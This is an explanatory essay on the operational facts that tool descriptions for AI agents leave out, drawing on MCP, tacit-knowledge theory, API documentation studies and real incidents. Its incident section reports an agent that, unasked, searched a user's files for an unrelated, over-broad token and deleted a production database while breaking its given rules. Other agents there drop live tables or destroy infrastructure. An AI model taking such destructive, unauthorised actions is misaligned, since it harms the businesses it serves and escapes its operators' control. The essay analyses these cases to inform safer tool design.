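# Tacit operational knowledge missing from tool descriptions given to AI agents

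## What is a tool description, and what knowledge does it leave out?

A tool description is a short text from which an AI agent learns what a piece of software does. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any function that a developer has made available to the agent, such as a database query, a weather lookup, a payment or the deletion of a file. Without tools, a language model can only produce text. The description and a list of parameters are usually the only information the agent has about a tool when it decides whether and how to use it.

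Programmers have long written tool descriptions for one another. A human reading a terse description of a function can also draw on experience with similar systems, ask colleagues, remember the last outage, and try things on a test copy first. An agent has only its training and the description. Tacit operational knowledge is what experienced users know about using a tool safely that its documentation does not state, for example that a deletion is final or that a command works on the live database rather than a copy.

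### How an agent comes to make a call

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which programs called servers offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs this exchange, sets out the messages on each side. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, illustrate the sequence with a user who wants to know Apple's income in the third quarter of 2025:

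1. The application that runs the agent sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool it offers. A definition has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, their types and their allowed values.
2. The application copies these definitions into the model's context, the text from which the model works, next to the user's question.
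3. The model picks a tool and arguments and writes a structured request: `get_financial_statement`, with `AAPL` as the ticker and `quarterly_income_statement` as the type.
4. The application forwards the request as a `tools/call` message. The server runs its code and sends back the income statements.
5. The application adds this result to the context, and the model either requests another call or writes its answer to the user.

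The standard recommends, without requiring it, that a person should always be able to refuse a call.

Tools outside MCP follow much the same loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and the shape of their inputs and outputs, and the model chooses which operations to use and when. The model only issues requests, which the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out. Claude "never receives your implementation" and has only the schema and the returned result.

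A tool description therefore serves as both documentation for developers and instructions for the model. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template its software uses to insert tool definitions directly into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. Hasan and colleagues treat a description as both a specification and a prompt, so a flaw in it can be both a wrong requirement and bad guidance. Their example is a real description from a server for Yahoo Finance data. It advises the caller to use either `period` or "start and end", but it doesn't define start and end as parameters or give a date format. In their hypothetical scenario, the model falls back on `period` and fetches years of prices to answer a question about one month.

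Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, put the agent's position into notation. A tool has four parts: a name *n*, documentation *d*, parameters *p* and the executable function *e*. Given a user's query *q* and *k* tools, the model *M* samples its next stretch of text *s* from

*P*<sub>M</sub>( *s* | *q*, (*n*₁, *d*₁, *p*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *p*ₖ) ).

The function *e* does not appear to the right of the bar. The application computes *r* = *e*(arguments) only after a call, then appends *r* to the context, so the model's next output can depend on it. One result gives little evidence about the function. For example, if *e* makes a payment of 40 and returns "success", the model cannot tell from *r* whether the customer received 40 dollars or 40 cents.

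Error messages can supply some of the knowledge that a tool description leaves out. Under the MCP standard, servers should report a failed operation in words the model can use, and the standard's sample message explains that a departure date must be in the future. An agent that receives this message learns a precondition, which is something that must be true before a call for the call to work or be safe. But it learns this only because the call failed, and a wrong call that succeeds produces no such message.

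A model sometimes knows more about a tool than its description contains. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a few common tools, such as a command shell and a text editor, and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs using them. The company reports that its models call these tools more reliably than equivalent custom ones. A model may also have seen a well-known payment or cloud service in its training data, and an agent working inside a code repository can sometimes read a tool's source code. None of this helps much with a company's internal functions, and Anthropic says that tools that call into "application-specific logic" make up the vast majority of its tool traffic.

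### Tacit knowledge

The literature on knowledge that people have but do not put into words begins with the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 2009), a reissue of a book from the 1960s, starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". In Polanyi's example, most people can pick out a familiar face among a million but cannot explain how. The philosophical critique *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that "cannot tell" might mean that nobody can ever tell, or only that nobody can tell all of it at one time.

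That ambiguity matters for tool descriptions because a developer can add missing knowledge only if it can be put into words. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (2010), distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic knowledge sits in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the sense of how to ride in traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins calls the relational kind tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to know. Collins thinks that people can in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that collective knowledge resists this "as far as we can foresee".

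A single laboratory procedure can involve both knowledge that is easy to write down and knowledge that is not. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, ring for an extraordinarily long time. Western laboratories failed to reproduce the measurement until the summer of 1999, when a Moscow physicist worked beside a group in Glasgow. Collins observed some of this work and recorded what the Glasgow group learned in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Two of the lessons could each have been written in a sentence. The crystal should hang on as short a thread as possible, and trial runs do not need the best vacuum, which saves more than an hour of pumping each time. The right amount of grease for the thread was harder to describe. The Moscow group's book mentioned pork fat, but there is no vocabulary for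 the amount, and one Glasgow physicist judged it by the look of the band that the thread left on the crystal.

The most common reason for the plain omissions is what Collins calls mismatched salience, where A does not realise that B needs telling and B does not know what to ask. This closely fits the writer and reader of a tool description. A developer who has worked on one payment system for years no longer notices that it counts in cents, and an agent with no hint of this does not ask. In the laboratory, the two sides solved the problem by watching each other work, but an agent that first meets a tool through a line of text does not get to watch the developer use it.

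Another of Collins's reasons is lack of space, since journals do not print every detail of an experiment. Space is also limited in tool descriptions. Model Context Protocol (2025), in a blog post for server developers, warns that a model's context has limited space and that models become less able to follow everything in it as the text grows. Developers therefore leave some details out on purpose, and writing everything down would make it harder for a model to follow it all.

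Hallinan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of opacity in tools. A tool has documentation opacity if its behaviour is regular and describable but the documentation is missing or inaccurate. They consider this often inevitable, because old systems depend on unwritten "tribal" knowledge and open marketplaces of MCP tools contain inconsistent descriptions. A tool has intrinsic opacity if its behaviour is too complex to describe in full. A search engine's schema, for example, may have a single text field, but its ranking depends on so many factors that even its developers cannot predict the results of every query. Their benchmark tests whether agents can learn how opaque tools behave by using them.

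Documentation opacity largely coincides with relational tacit knowledge, but intrinsic opacity does not match Collins's harder categories. Collins counted it as tacit knowledge when early laser builders copied short electrical leads from working machines without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this may be tacit but is hardly knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the leads. Software also has many properties that nobody knows about. For example, no developer may ever have checked how a function behaves when two callers reach it in the same second. Interviewing experienced users would recover their tacit knowledge of the tool, but only testing or an accident would reveal this behavior.

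### The facts that go missing

Most of the operational facts that matter for safety can be described. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague, and to state the context they would otherwise take for granted, including special query formats, niche terms, and how the underlying resources relate. These facts mostly help a call return the right data. A new colleague would also need to know what can go wrong, which is a longer list. In the table below, the examples for call order, side effects and rate limits come from the MCP blog's post for server developers, and the others are invented in the same style.

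| Kind of fact | Example of what a description may omit |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | `ship_order` assumes that someone has already checked the stock. |
| Call order | A safe migration runs `validate_schema`, then `create_backup`, then `migrate_schema`. |
| Side effects | `cache_clear` also invalidates the results of all the `fetch` tools. |
| Reversibility | `delete_project` keeps no copy from which to restore. |
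| Retries | A second `send_invoice` bills the customer again. |
| Units and defaults | `resize_disk` counts in gigabytes and, without a disk name, resizes the main disk. |
| Live or test environment | `run_query` goes to the production database. |
| Cost and rate limits | The database connection tools accept ten requests a minute. |
| Authority | Only the finance team may order a `change_bank_details`. |

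The tool's author cannot supply all of these facts. Whether `run_query` reaches the production database depends on the credentials entered at installation, and who may change bank details depends on the company. A vendor who writes one description for thousands of customers cannot know either fact. The administrators and managers on site do know them, but often never see the description.

MCP has dedicated fields for a few of these facts. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints that a developer can attach to a tool as annotations: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is idempotent (repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect), and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. Each hint defaults to the worst case if the developer leaves it blank. The hints are mainly for the application, which can use them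 to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Many servers don't include them.

Everything else has to go into free text or be left out. The schema has room for a note on each parameter, which is the natural place to give units. For facts that span several tools, a server can supply general instructions, though each application decides what to do with them. GitHub (2025) adopted these instructions for its own MCP server to convey rules such as always using one tool before another. The standard defines the description field only as a "human-readable description of functionality", but its advice on tools that keep state between calls is more specific. If a tool creates a shopping basket, for instance, developers should write the basket's lifetime into the tool's description, so that the model can see that baskets expire after 24 hours. This makes a piece of tacit operational knowledge explicit.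 It does not seem to be common practice, as Hasan and colleagues found at least one defect in 97.1% of the 856 tool descriptions they examined.

### A refund tool with a three-word description

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent a function `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` with the full description "Refunds an order." The schema requires text for `order_id` and a number for `amount`. The description and schema are accurate, but they leave out four things that the developers who built the function know: amounts are in cents, repeating an identical call issues another refund, nobody can reverse a refund, and refunds above $200 need a manager's approval.

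The agent owes a customer $40, and in one run it sends 40 as the amount. The number is valid, so the function runs and the server reports success, but the customer receives 40 cents. The agent has no reason to think anything went wrong, and it writes to the customer that $40 is on its way.

In another run the agent sends 4000, perhaps because it has seen other payment services that count in cents, or an order record with the price in cents. The $40 payment goes through, but the server replies too late and the application reports a timeout, which doesn't show whether the payment succeeded. The agent sends the same call again. Repeating a weather lookup would be harmless, but repeating this call pays the customer twice, for a total of $80.

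Every call in both runs satisfies the schema. The second agent knew the unit, which the first did not, but it still lost the shop $40 by paying twice. The first error is easier to fix. If someone notices that only 40 cents was paid, one more call for 3960 makes up the difference, because each call makes a new payment. The tool can't recover the extra $40 from the second run.

The protocol's hints would cover part of this. An honest developer would mark the tool as not idempotent, and an application that honours the hint would not repeat the call automatically after a timeout. But MCP advises developers to set the hint for destructive changes to false when a tool makes only additive changes. A refund adds a transaction and overwrites nothing, so a developer who follows this advice literally could turn off a warning on a payment that nobody can take back. No hint covers the cents or the approval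 rule.

The approval rule didn't affect either run because each call was for $40 or less. It would apply to a debt of $300, and the outcome would then depend on whether the code enforces the limit or staff only follow it by habit, which the description also omits. If the code checks the amount, the call fails, and the agent may receive a message that mentions a manager. If it doesn't, the agent's call for 30000 cents goes through without approval.

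## How does a missing fact lead to a harmful call?

The two refund runs are invented, but in April 2026 an agent made a real call of the same kind. The request was valid, the server carried it out, and a small software company lost its live database. This was a harmful call, meaning one that causes loss or an unauthorised change, whether or not the agent completes its task. The company's founder and its hosting provider both published detailed accounts, so we can examine how much of the harm came from facts that the agent and its users lacked.

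### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage where a hosted database keeps its data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

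The volume was at Railway, a cloud company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Railway accepts a deletion request from a program only if the request carries a token, which works like a password for the account. The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent then used `curl`, a common command for sending web requests, to send one instruction to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service:

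`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

The instruction specifies a volume but not an environment. This volume held production data (the live records of PocketOS's customers), and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased Railway's backups of the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable.

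Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all customers, whether or not they have set up their own. The API call had set off a chain of further deletions that made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services.

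When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it answered that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume "would be scoped to staging only". It said it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID or read Railway's documentation. This answer is the only direct evidence of what the agent assumed, and it is weak evidence because a model explaining an earlier action generates new text from the conversation, and its explanation may not match what produced the call. Crane's post includes the command and the agent's answer but not the execution trace, the record of the agent's calls and their results, which would show what it had looked at before making the call.

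### What Railway had written about deletion

Railway's dashboard already protected against this kind of accident by giving customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

Customers could easily have missed the difference. In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, online by February 2026, Abdelwahab told readers that "you get a 48-hour grace period" to undo deletions, and did not limit the promise to the dashboard. The post also shows, in both code and words, that one function deletes a volume immediately if the request lacks an instruction to delay, a user or a "patch ID", which identifies a set of changes that a customer has prepared for review. A careful programmer could have concluded that some deletions skip the wait, but would not have learned from the post that `volumeDelete` was one of them.

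At least one Railway employee knew that the 48-hour window did not cover deletions made through the API. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer asked for help on the company's support forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). A database would not start because two volumes were assigned to the same place in its file system, and the customer had used `volumeDelete` to remove the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the window "only applies to deletions made through the Railway dashboard UI" and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". This is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since it could be put into two sentences, as the employee did after the customer had lost data. The knowledge does not seem to have spread through the company, because Railway's chief executive responded to Crane's first report with "That 1000%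 shouldn't be possible."

The API's own documentation was accurate but brief. On 14 April, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* had one sentence about deletion: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." The page did not mention backups, environments or the dashboard's different behaviour. Crane later found the rule about backups elsewhere in Railway's documentation, where the company had written that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

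### Would removing each cause have stopped the call?

There is good evidence for three explanations of the deletion: Railway's documentation left out important facts, the token allowed too much, and the agent behaved badly. One way to compare them is to ask, for each cause, whether the agent would still have deleted the database without it.

Better documentation of `volumeDelete` would probably not have stopped the agent. By its own account, it read none of Railway's documentation, and the one relevant sentence there already described the deletion as permanent. A note that the dashboard's 48 hours did not apply might not have changed much either, because the agent supposedly believed it was deleting a staging volume, and permanently losing test data usually does little harm. The more important fact was that the call would affect production. Railway's API reference did not include this, but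 it defined a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment. A careful reader might have inferred from that definition that a deletion by volume ID alone was not necessarily confined to staging.

An agent may also never see a better description. PocketOS's agent sent its request with a general command that can reach any service on the internet, and no description of such a command can cover them all. Abdelwahab wants agents to use the routes Railway designed for them, such as its MCP server with a fixed set of tools, instead of "a raw API endpoint". But an agent with both the official tools and a command line can still use the command line, and PocketOS's agent had a token that worked there.

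A dedicated tool does not always come with better information either. Glama, a public directory of MCP servers, lists a tool called *volume_delete* from an unofficial Railway server. The tool's description recommends it for "storage cleanup" and does not mention that the deletion is permanent, so it gives less of the relevant information than Railway's own sentence did. It also advises making a backup first with another tool. Before Railway's later changes, an agent that followed this advice could have created a backup and then deleted it together with the volume.

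A one-sentence warning to Crane might have prevented this call. Crane reports that Railway's page for creating tokens did not warn that a token made for managing domains could also delete volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known. Crane makes this claim in hindsight, but it is plausible, and the call would have failed without the stored token. Missing knowledge can therefore lead to a harmful call through the person who sets up the agent's environment, even if the agent never reads any documentation.

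A narrower token would have stopped this request. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it allowed everything. But according to Abdelwahab, customers could create tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to a single environment. Outside apps had a separate route, in which users explicitly granted permissions. Crane's token was the broadest type, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which type to pick. With a token for the staging environment alone, Railway's server should have refused to delete production data. A token for the whole project would not have helped if staging and production belonged to the same project. Crane needed a token that could only manage domains, but none of the three types Abdelwahab describes limits a program to one kind of operation.

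This answer is weaker than it looks, because the agent had already responded to one obstacle by searching the user's files for a credential, and after a refusal it might have searched for another. Narrow permissions also do little when the task requires the dangerous permission. The customer who lost data on 13 April needed, and was entitled, to delete a volume.

With better judgement, the agent would have stopped before the call. It could have reported the credential mismatch and waited, or asked before using a token it had found by accident. Even a perfect description of `volumeDelete` would not have affected either decision. Deleting a disk is also a strange response to a login problem, and neither thin documentation nor a powerful token explains why the agent tried it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X criticised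 PocketOS for giving critical work to an agent at all.

Nobody can simply remove the cause that this explanation identifies. PocketOS was already paying for one of the most capable models of the time and had given the agent rules, two of which the agent quoted in its answer to Crane. One told it never to guess, and if its account is right, it clearly broke that rule. The other banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the intent of this rule but not its wording. Experiments, rather than one incident, are needed to show whether rules like these reduce harmful calls in general.

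Judgement and missing knowledge are also hard to separate in this case. If the agent's answer is accurate, its immediate mistake was a false belief about which environment the call would affect. A more cautious agent would have checked that belief, and even a reckless one might have left the volume alone if it had known the correct environment. The deletion depended on the missing fact, the failure to check, and the token, which was the easiest of the three for PocketOS or Railway to change.

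An undo window in the API would not have prevented the call, but it would have spared PocketOS the lost weekend. The unwritten difference between Railway's dashboard and its API probably did the most damage here, because a customer who believes that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours has less reason to keep a separate copy of the data. Crane could not have prepared for an immediate deletion that also removed the backups without knowing that one was possible.

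### Live databases mistaken for disposable ones

Missing knowledge seems to have played a larger part in an accident three months later. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that on 28 July an agent running Claude Opus 5 dropped all 22 tables of a live database while repairing the structure of a developer's personal project. The agent was using Prisma, a database toolkit. To work out how a database's structure has changed, Prisma can replay the project's past changes, called migrations, in a second database called the shadow database. It empties the shadow database first so that the replay starts from nothing. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database.

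Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in the Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. After emptying the database, Prisma began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables that weren't in those migrations disappeared, and the others lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent then stopped to check for damage and told the developer what it had done. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

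The word "diff" suggests a harmless comparison. Prisma's *diff* reference page describes the command as a way to compare two database structures and does not mention that a database may lose its contents. That page covers version 7, which no longer accepts the shadow database's address as part of the command, so the project was presumably on an older version. The warning is on a separate conceptual page, *About the shadow database*, so someone who looks up only the command will not see it. That page tells users not to give the same address for the real database and the shadow database, because this "might delete all the data in your database".

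The same three causes look different here. The agent had permission to work on the live database, and the published accounts mention no rule against what it did. It was using the command for its normal purpose and did not need an empty database. Stating in the command's help text that Prisma will erase the shadow database would have been more likely to prevent this call than any change to Railway's API reference would have been to prevent the PocketOS one.

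It is still unclear whether the agent lacked the information that Prisma empties the shadow database, or had it but mistook the live database for a temporary one, which is how Antipov describes the mistake. Better documentation from Prisma would help only in the first case. In the second, the agent needed information about which database a particular address pointed to, and that depends on how the developer had set up the project. Restricted access would have prevented this in both cases, since Prisma cannot empty a database with a read-only credential.

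People make this mistake too. In the same month, azarapersi's post on Railway's support forum, *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, described running the same command with a production address in the same place. The database belonged to a working business and had gone through 66 migrations, but now had no tables. The customer had no backups, and Railway could not restore the data. The post is in the first person and mentions no agent. Evidently, human users of the tool also lack some of the knowledge that agents lack, or forget it at the wrong moment.

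Prisma considers such accidents "tool failures" and not really agent failures. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, points out that under the old design, one address in the wrong field was enough to erase a real database without confirmation. Madden was promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database, so the company had a commercial reason to blame the old design. The argument still fits the July cases well, because a person and an agent made the same mistake within weeks of each other.

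In another incident, the toolmaker's documentation could not have contained the missing fact. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the servers and databases it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` removes what is on that list. Tom's Hardware reports that Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and forgotten to supply the state file. This led to duplicate resources, which the agent then set out to remove.

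The agent unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one, which described the live system of DataTalks.Club, a site with years of course data. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, reports in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he did not notice the replacement and did not stop the agent from running `terraform destroy`. It seemed logical to him that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. The command destroyed the database, the network and the servers. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

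Terraform users know that `destroy` removes what is in the state file. The outcome depended on which system the state file on that laptop described at that moment, and the agent itself had changed that shortly before. Grigorev was following the agent's work and had the experience that usually protects human users, but that experience now supported the wrong conclusion. The agent could have found the mismatch by comparing the resources in the file with the duplicates it meant to remove, and Grigorev could have found it by reading the list before approving the command.

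### A safety feature with its own missing fact

Railway changed its API within about a week of the PocketOS deletion. It announced in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the API now had the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard. The company also began delaying backup deletions and promised to make clearer what each type of token can access. In a reply to sungkhum's support thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway confirmed that it had changed the operation PocketOS's agent had called.

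In May, the delay unexpectedly stopped an anonymous customer from reinstalling a service they had deleted, according to the thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*. Railway refused because the account had exceeded its resource limit. The old volume still counted towards that limit during its 48-hour grace period.

A worse misunderstanding came up in August, when a customer called meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, tried to remove a volume left over from moving a database to another region. Railway's command-line tool reported that it had deleted the volume, and the API returned "true", but the volume was still listed. The customer concluded that the deletion had failed and tried again, first through the API and then by attaching the volume to new services and deleting either the volume or the services. Railway's automated support explained that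 the first attempt had worked and that the volume would stay visible until the 48 hours were over. The customer replied that a message such as "queued for deletion" would have ended the search "at the first attempt instead of the fifth".

This customer checked the result of the call instead of trusting the success message, as a careful agent should, but the check was misleading because nobody had mentioned the delay. Repeating the deletion did no damage, since the volume was already due to disappear, but what a user or an agent tries next may be dangerous. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) made the same mistake that month and tried several other routes, including Railway's own dashboard agent and creating and deleting a throwaway service. The project also contained a live production volume with a similar name, which alfer-svg asked Railway's staff not to touch. Nobody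 lost data, but the customer of 13 April had lost a production database by choosing the wrong one of two volumes, and every unnecessary attempt increases the risk of that error.

Railway was slow to update its documentation after the behaviour changed. On 11 August, *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still contained the same sentence about permanent deletion. That sentence was accurate in April, although it omitted the contrast with the dashboard. By August it also omitted the 48 hours in which a customer could reverse the deletion. As of 5 December, Railway's command-line reference includes a note that the command for deleting single files from a volume "refuses to run when invoked by an AI agent". The entry for deleting the whole volume has no such note and still does not mention the 48 hours.

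## What did studies of human programmers find about API documentation and misuse?

Railway and Prisma wrote their documentation for programmers, and researchers were studying how programmers use such documentation long before agents read it. Most of this research concerns libraries, which are packages of code that other programs can use. A library's API is the set of functions it offers to those programs, just as Railway's API is the set of requests its servers accept. Reference documentation normally has a separate entry for each function, and each entry serves much the same purpose as a tool description.

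*Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (2025) defines API misuse as any deviation from an API's intended usage, such as leaving out a required call, passing an unsupported value, or passing the wrong type of data. For example, Java's `renameTo` function moves a file and returns `true` if the move succeeds or `false` if it fails. According to its documentation, programmers should always check this value, because the move can fail without stopping the program. If a program tries to move last night's backup to a new folder, ignores a `false` result, and then clears the old folder, it deletes the backup. A program that clears the old folder first has the calls in the wrong order and deletes the backup every time.

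Interface misuse is a call that breaks the declared input rules, such as passing text where a function requires a number. A computer can usually reject it. Semantic misuse is a call that follows those rules but is wrong for the task or situation. Every call in the two backup programs is valid, so the misuse in both is semantic, as it was in the 40-cent refund.

### What reference documentation contains

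Monperrus, Eichberg and colleagues (2012), in *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?*, studied directives, which are statements that make programmers aware of rules and guidelines for using an API. They searched the documentation of three Java libraries for words such as "must", "before" and "warn", analysed 4,561 entries, and sorted the directives into 23 kinds. The table shows some that could also apply to an agent's tools.

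| Kind of directive | Example | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| No empty values | The timestamp must not be null (Java's word for "no value"). | 13.0% |
| Call order | Call `getKeyStore` before `getProtectionParameter`. | 6.2% |
| Simultaneous use | `HashedMap` is unsafe if several parts of a program use it at once. | 3.9% |
| Number range | A port number must lie between 0 and 65535. | 2.7% |
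| Other preconditions | A directory must be empty before it can be deleted. | 2.4% |
| Follow-up | Check whether renaming the file worked. | 0.9% |

The most common of these rules, which forbids passing null to a function, is also among the easiest to discover by breaking it. The program usually stops with an error at once, probably during testing. Breaking the rules on simultaneous use causes erratic faults that programmers struggle to trace.

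About 25% of the directives that Monperrus and colleagues counted in API documentation concern null values, number ranges, text formats or data types, and a tool's schema can now express most of these rules in a form that a computer checks. Another 27% are about extending a library's own code, which has no counterpart in a tool call. Most rules about call order, preconditions and follow-up still have to be written in words.

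The 23 kinds of directive leave out side effects, the changes a call makes beyond returning a result. Uri Dekel's earlier classification included them, but Monperrus and colleagues count a statement as a directive only if it requires something of the caller, and they regard most notes on side effects as warnings. A note that deleting a Railway volume also deletes its backups would be a warning. The study therefore doesn't measure how often documentation covers the kind of fact that mattered most at PocketOS.

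At least one directive appeared in 66.5% of the entries, but this overstates how common directives are, because the researchers chose the entries by searching for words that tend to appear in directives. Usually only one researcher read each entry, and they did not measure how often two readers would have agreed.

In *Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation*, Maalej and Robillard (2013) studied a random sample of 5,574 documentation entries from Java and .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Seventeen trained coders looked for 12 types of knowledge, and two of them judged each entry independently. Among entries for individual functions and data fields, about two thirds described what the item does, but only 10.1% in Java and 8.7% in .NET contained a directive, defined narrowly as a clear statement of what users may or may not do.

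Of the same entries, 43.3% in Java and 51.0% in .NET contained text of little or no value. A typical example restates a function's name as a sentence, as "Refunds an order" would for `issue_refund`. Maalej and Robillard found that such text tended to appear where useful information was missing, and they suspect that people sometimes write documentation just to avoid leaving an entry blank.

The figures for directives are uncertain too. In 18.6% of all Java entries and 17.1% of all .NET entries, the two coders disagreed about whether a directive was present. The researchers counted a directive as absent when they could not resolve a disagreement, so the true share may be higher, though still well below two thirds.

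Some functions have no special rules, so a documentation entry without a directive may still be complete. To measure omissions, researchers have to find the rules somewhere other than in the documentation. *An Observational Study on API Usage Constraints and Their Documentation* (2015) automatically detected four types of usage constraint in existing APIs and found that three were generally undocumented. This is better evidence of missing knowledge than a count of directives, but it covers only constraints that a program can detect. Whether a payment is reversible, for example, may depend on a bank's procedures rather than on the code.

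### The problems that programmers notice

In the first survey for *How API Documentation Fails*, Uddin and Robillard (2015) asked programmers and other software professionals at IBM for examples of good and bad documentation. They received responses from 69 people and sorted 79 complaints into ten types of problem. Incompleteness came up most often, with 20 examples, followed by ambiguity with 16 and bloat with 12. In one ambiguous example, the documentation said that a function returned a position in a table, but the respondent could not tell whether this was the position of an item's type tag or of its data.

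In a second survey, 254 people rated how often they ran into each problem and how much trouble it caused. Among those with an opinion about ambiguity, 26.5% had run into it frequently in the previous three months. Respondents rarely saw incorrect information but considered it serious when they did. Each of six problems, including incompleteness, ambiguity and incorrectness, had led at least one respondent to give up on an API and choose another. The more and less experienced halves of the respondents did not report significantly different problems.

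These surveys cover only problems that people noticed. Someone who cannot find out how a function works loses time or chooses another API but does not make a wrong call. A developer who wrongly assumes that amounts are in dollars has no reason to complain about the documentation until a customer receives too little money. The response rates were also low, about 10% and 24%, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer.

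### Experiments with documentation, libraries and warnings

Better documentation can help people use an unfamiliar web service correctly. In *Optimizing API Documentation*, Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert (2020) gave 22 developers five tasks with an API for shipping parcels, such as creating a return shipment. Participants had to choose the right type of request and fill in its parameters, which is close to what an agent does when it calls a tool. They did not write programs. Half used the provider's original documentation, and the other half used a version the researchers had reorganised around common tasks, with added explanations and examples ready to copy.

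The developers with the improved version completed 86.4% of the steps correctly and the others 74.2%, in about the same time overall. Since the researchers changed many things at once, the experiment cannot show which change helped. They also counted every error equally. Some participants built a valid request to create a shipment but missed the parameter that would send it to a particular drop-off station. With a real parcel, that omission might matter much more than a malformed request that the server rejects.

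In a laboratory experiment reported in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, four programming tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Each task had both secure and insecure solutions that worked, so the experiment could distinguish working solutions from safe ones. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose certificate, the digital proof of its identity, did not match its address. An app that accepts every certificate will connect, but an attacker can then pose as the server.

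The researchers varied where participants could look for help. Those who could use only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, produced working solutions for 67% of tasks, compared with 40% for those who could use only Android's official documentation. But only 18 of the Stack Overflow group's 35 working solutions were secure (51.4%), compared with 18 of 21 in the documentation group (85.7%). Both differences were statistically significant.

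The Stack Overflow and official documentation groups made about the same number of attempts, and each produced 18 secure solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 solutions that worked but were insecure, compared with three from the official documentation group, which failed to produce working code much more often. For an app, failing is usually the safer outcome, because a feature that does not work is unlikely to be released.

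Participants who could use any website did not get the combined strengths of official documentation and Stack Overflow. They visited more pages of the official documentation, but as time ran out they often copied code from Stack Overflow. Of their 29 working solutions, 19 were secure. The 14 professionals in the experiment completed slightly more tasks than the other participants, but their solutions were about as likely to be insecure. With so few professionals, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

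In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues compared the design of five libraries by asking 256 Python programmers each to use one for tasks such as creating a key and encrypting text. PyCrypto, the most popular, leaves many choices to the programmer, and some of the options are insecure. Keyczar makes most of these choices itself but is poorly documented.

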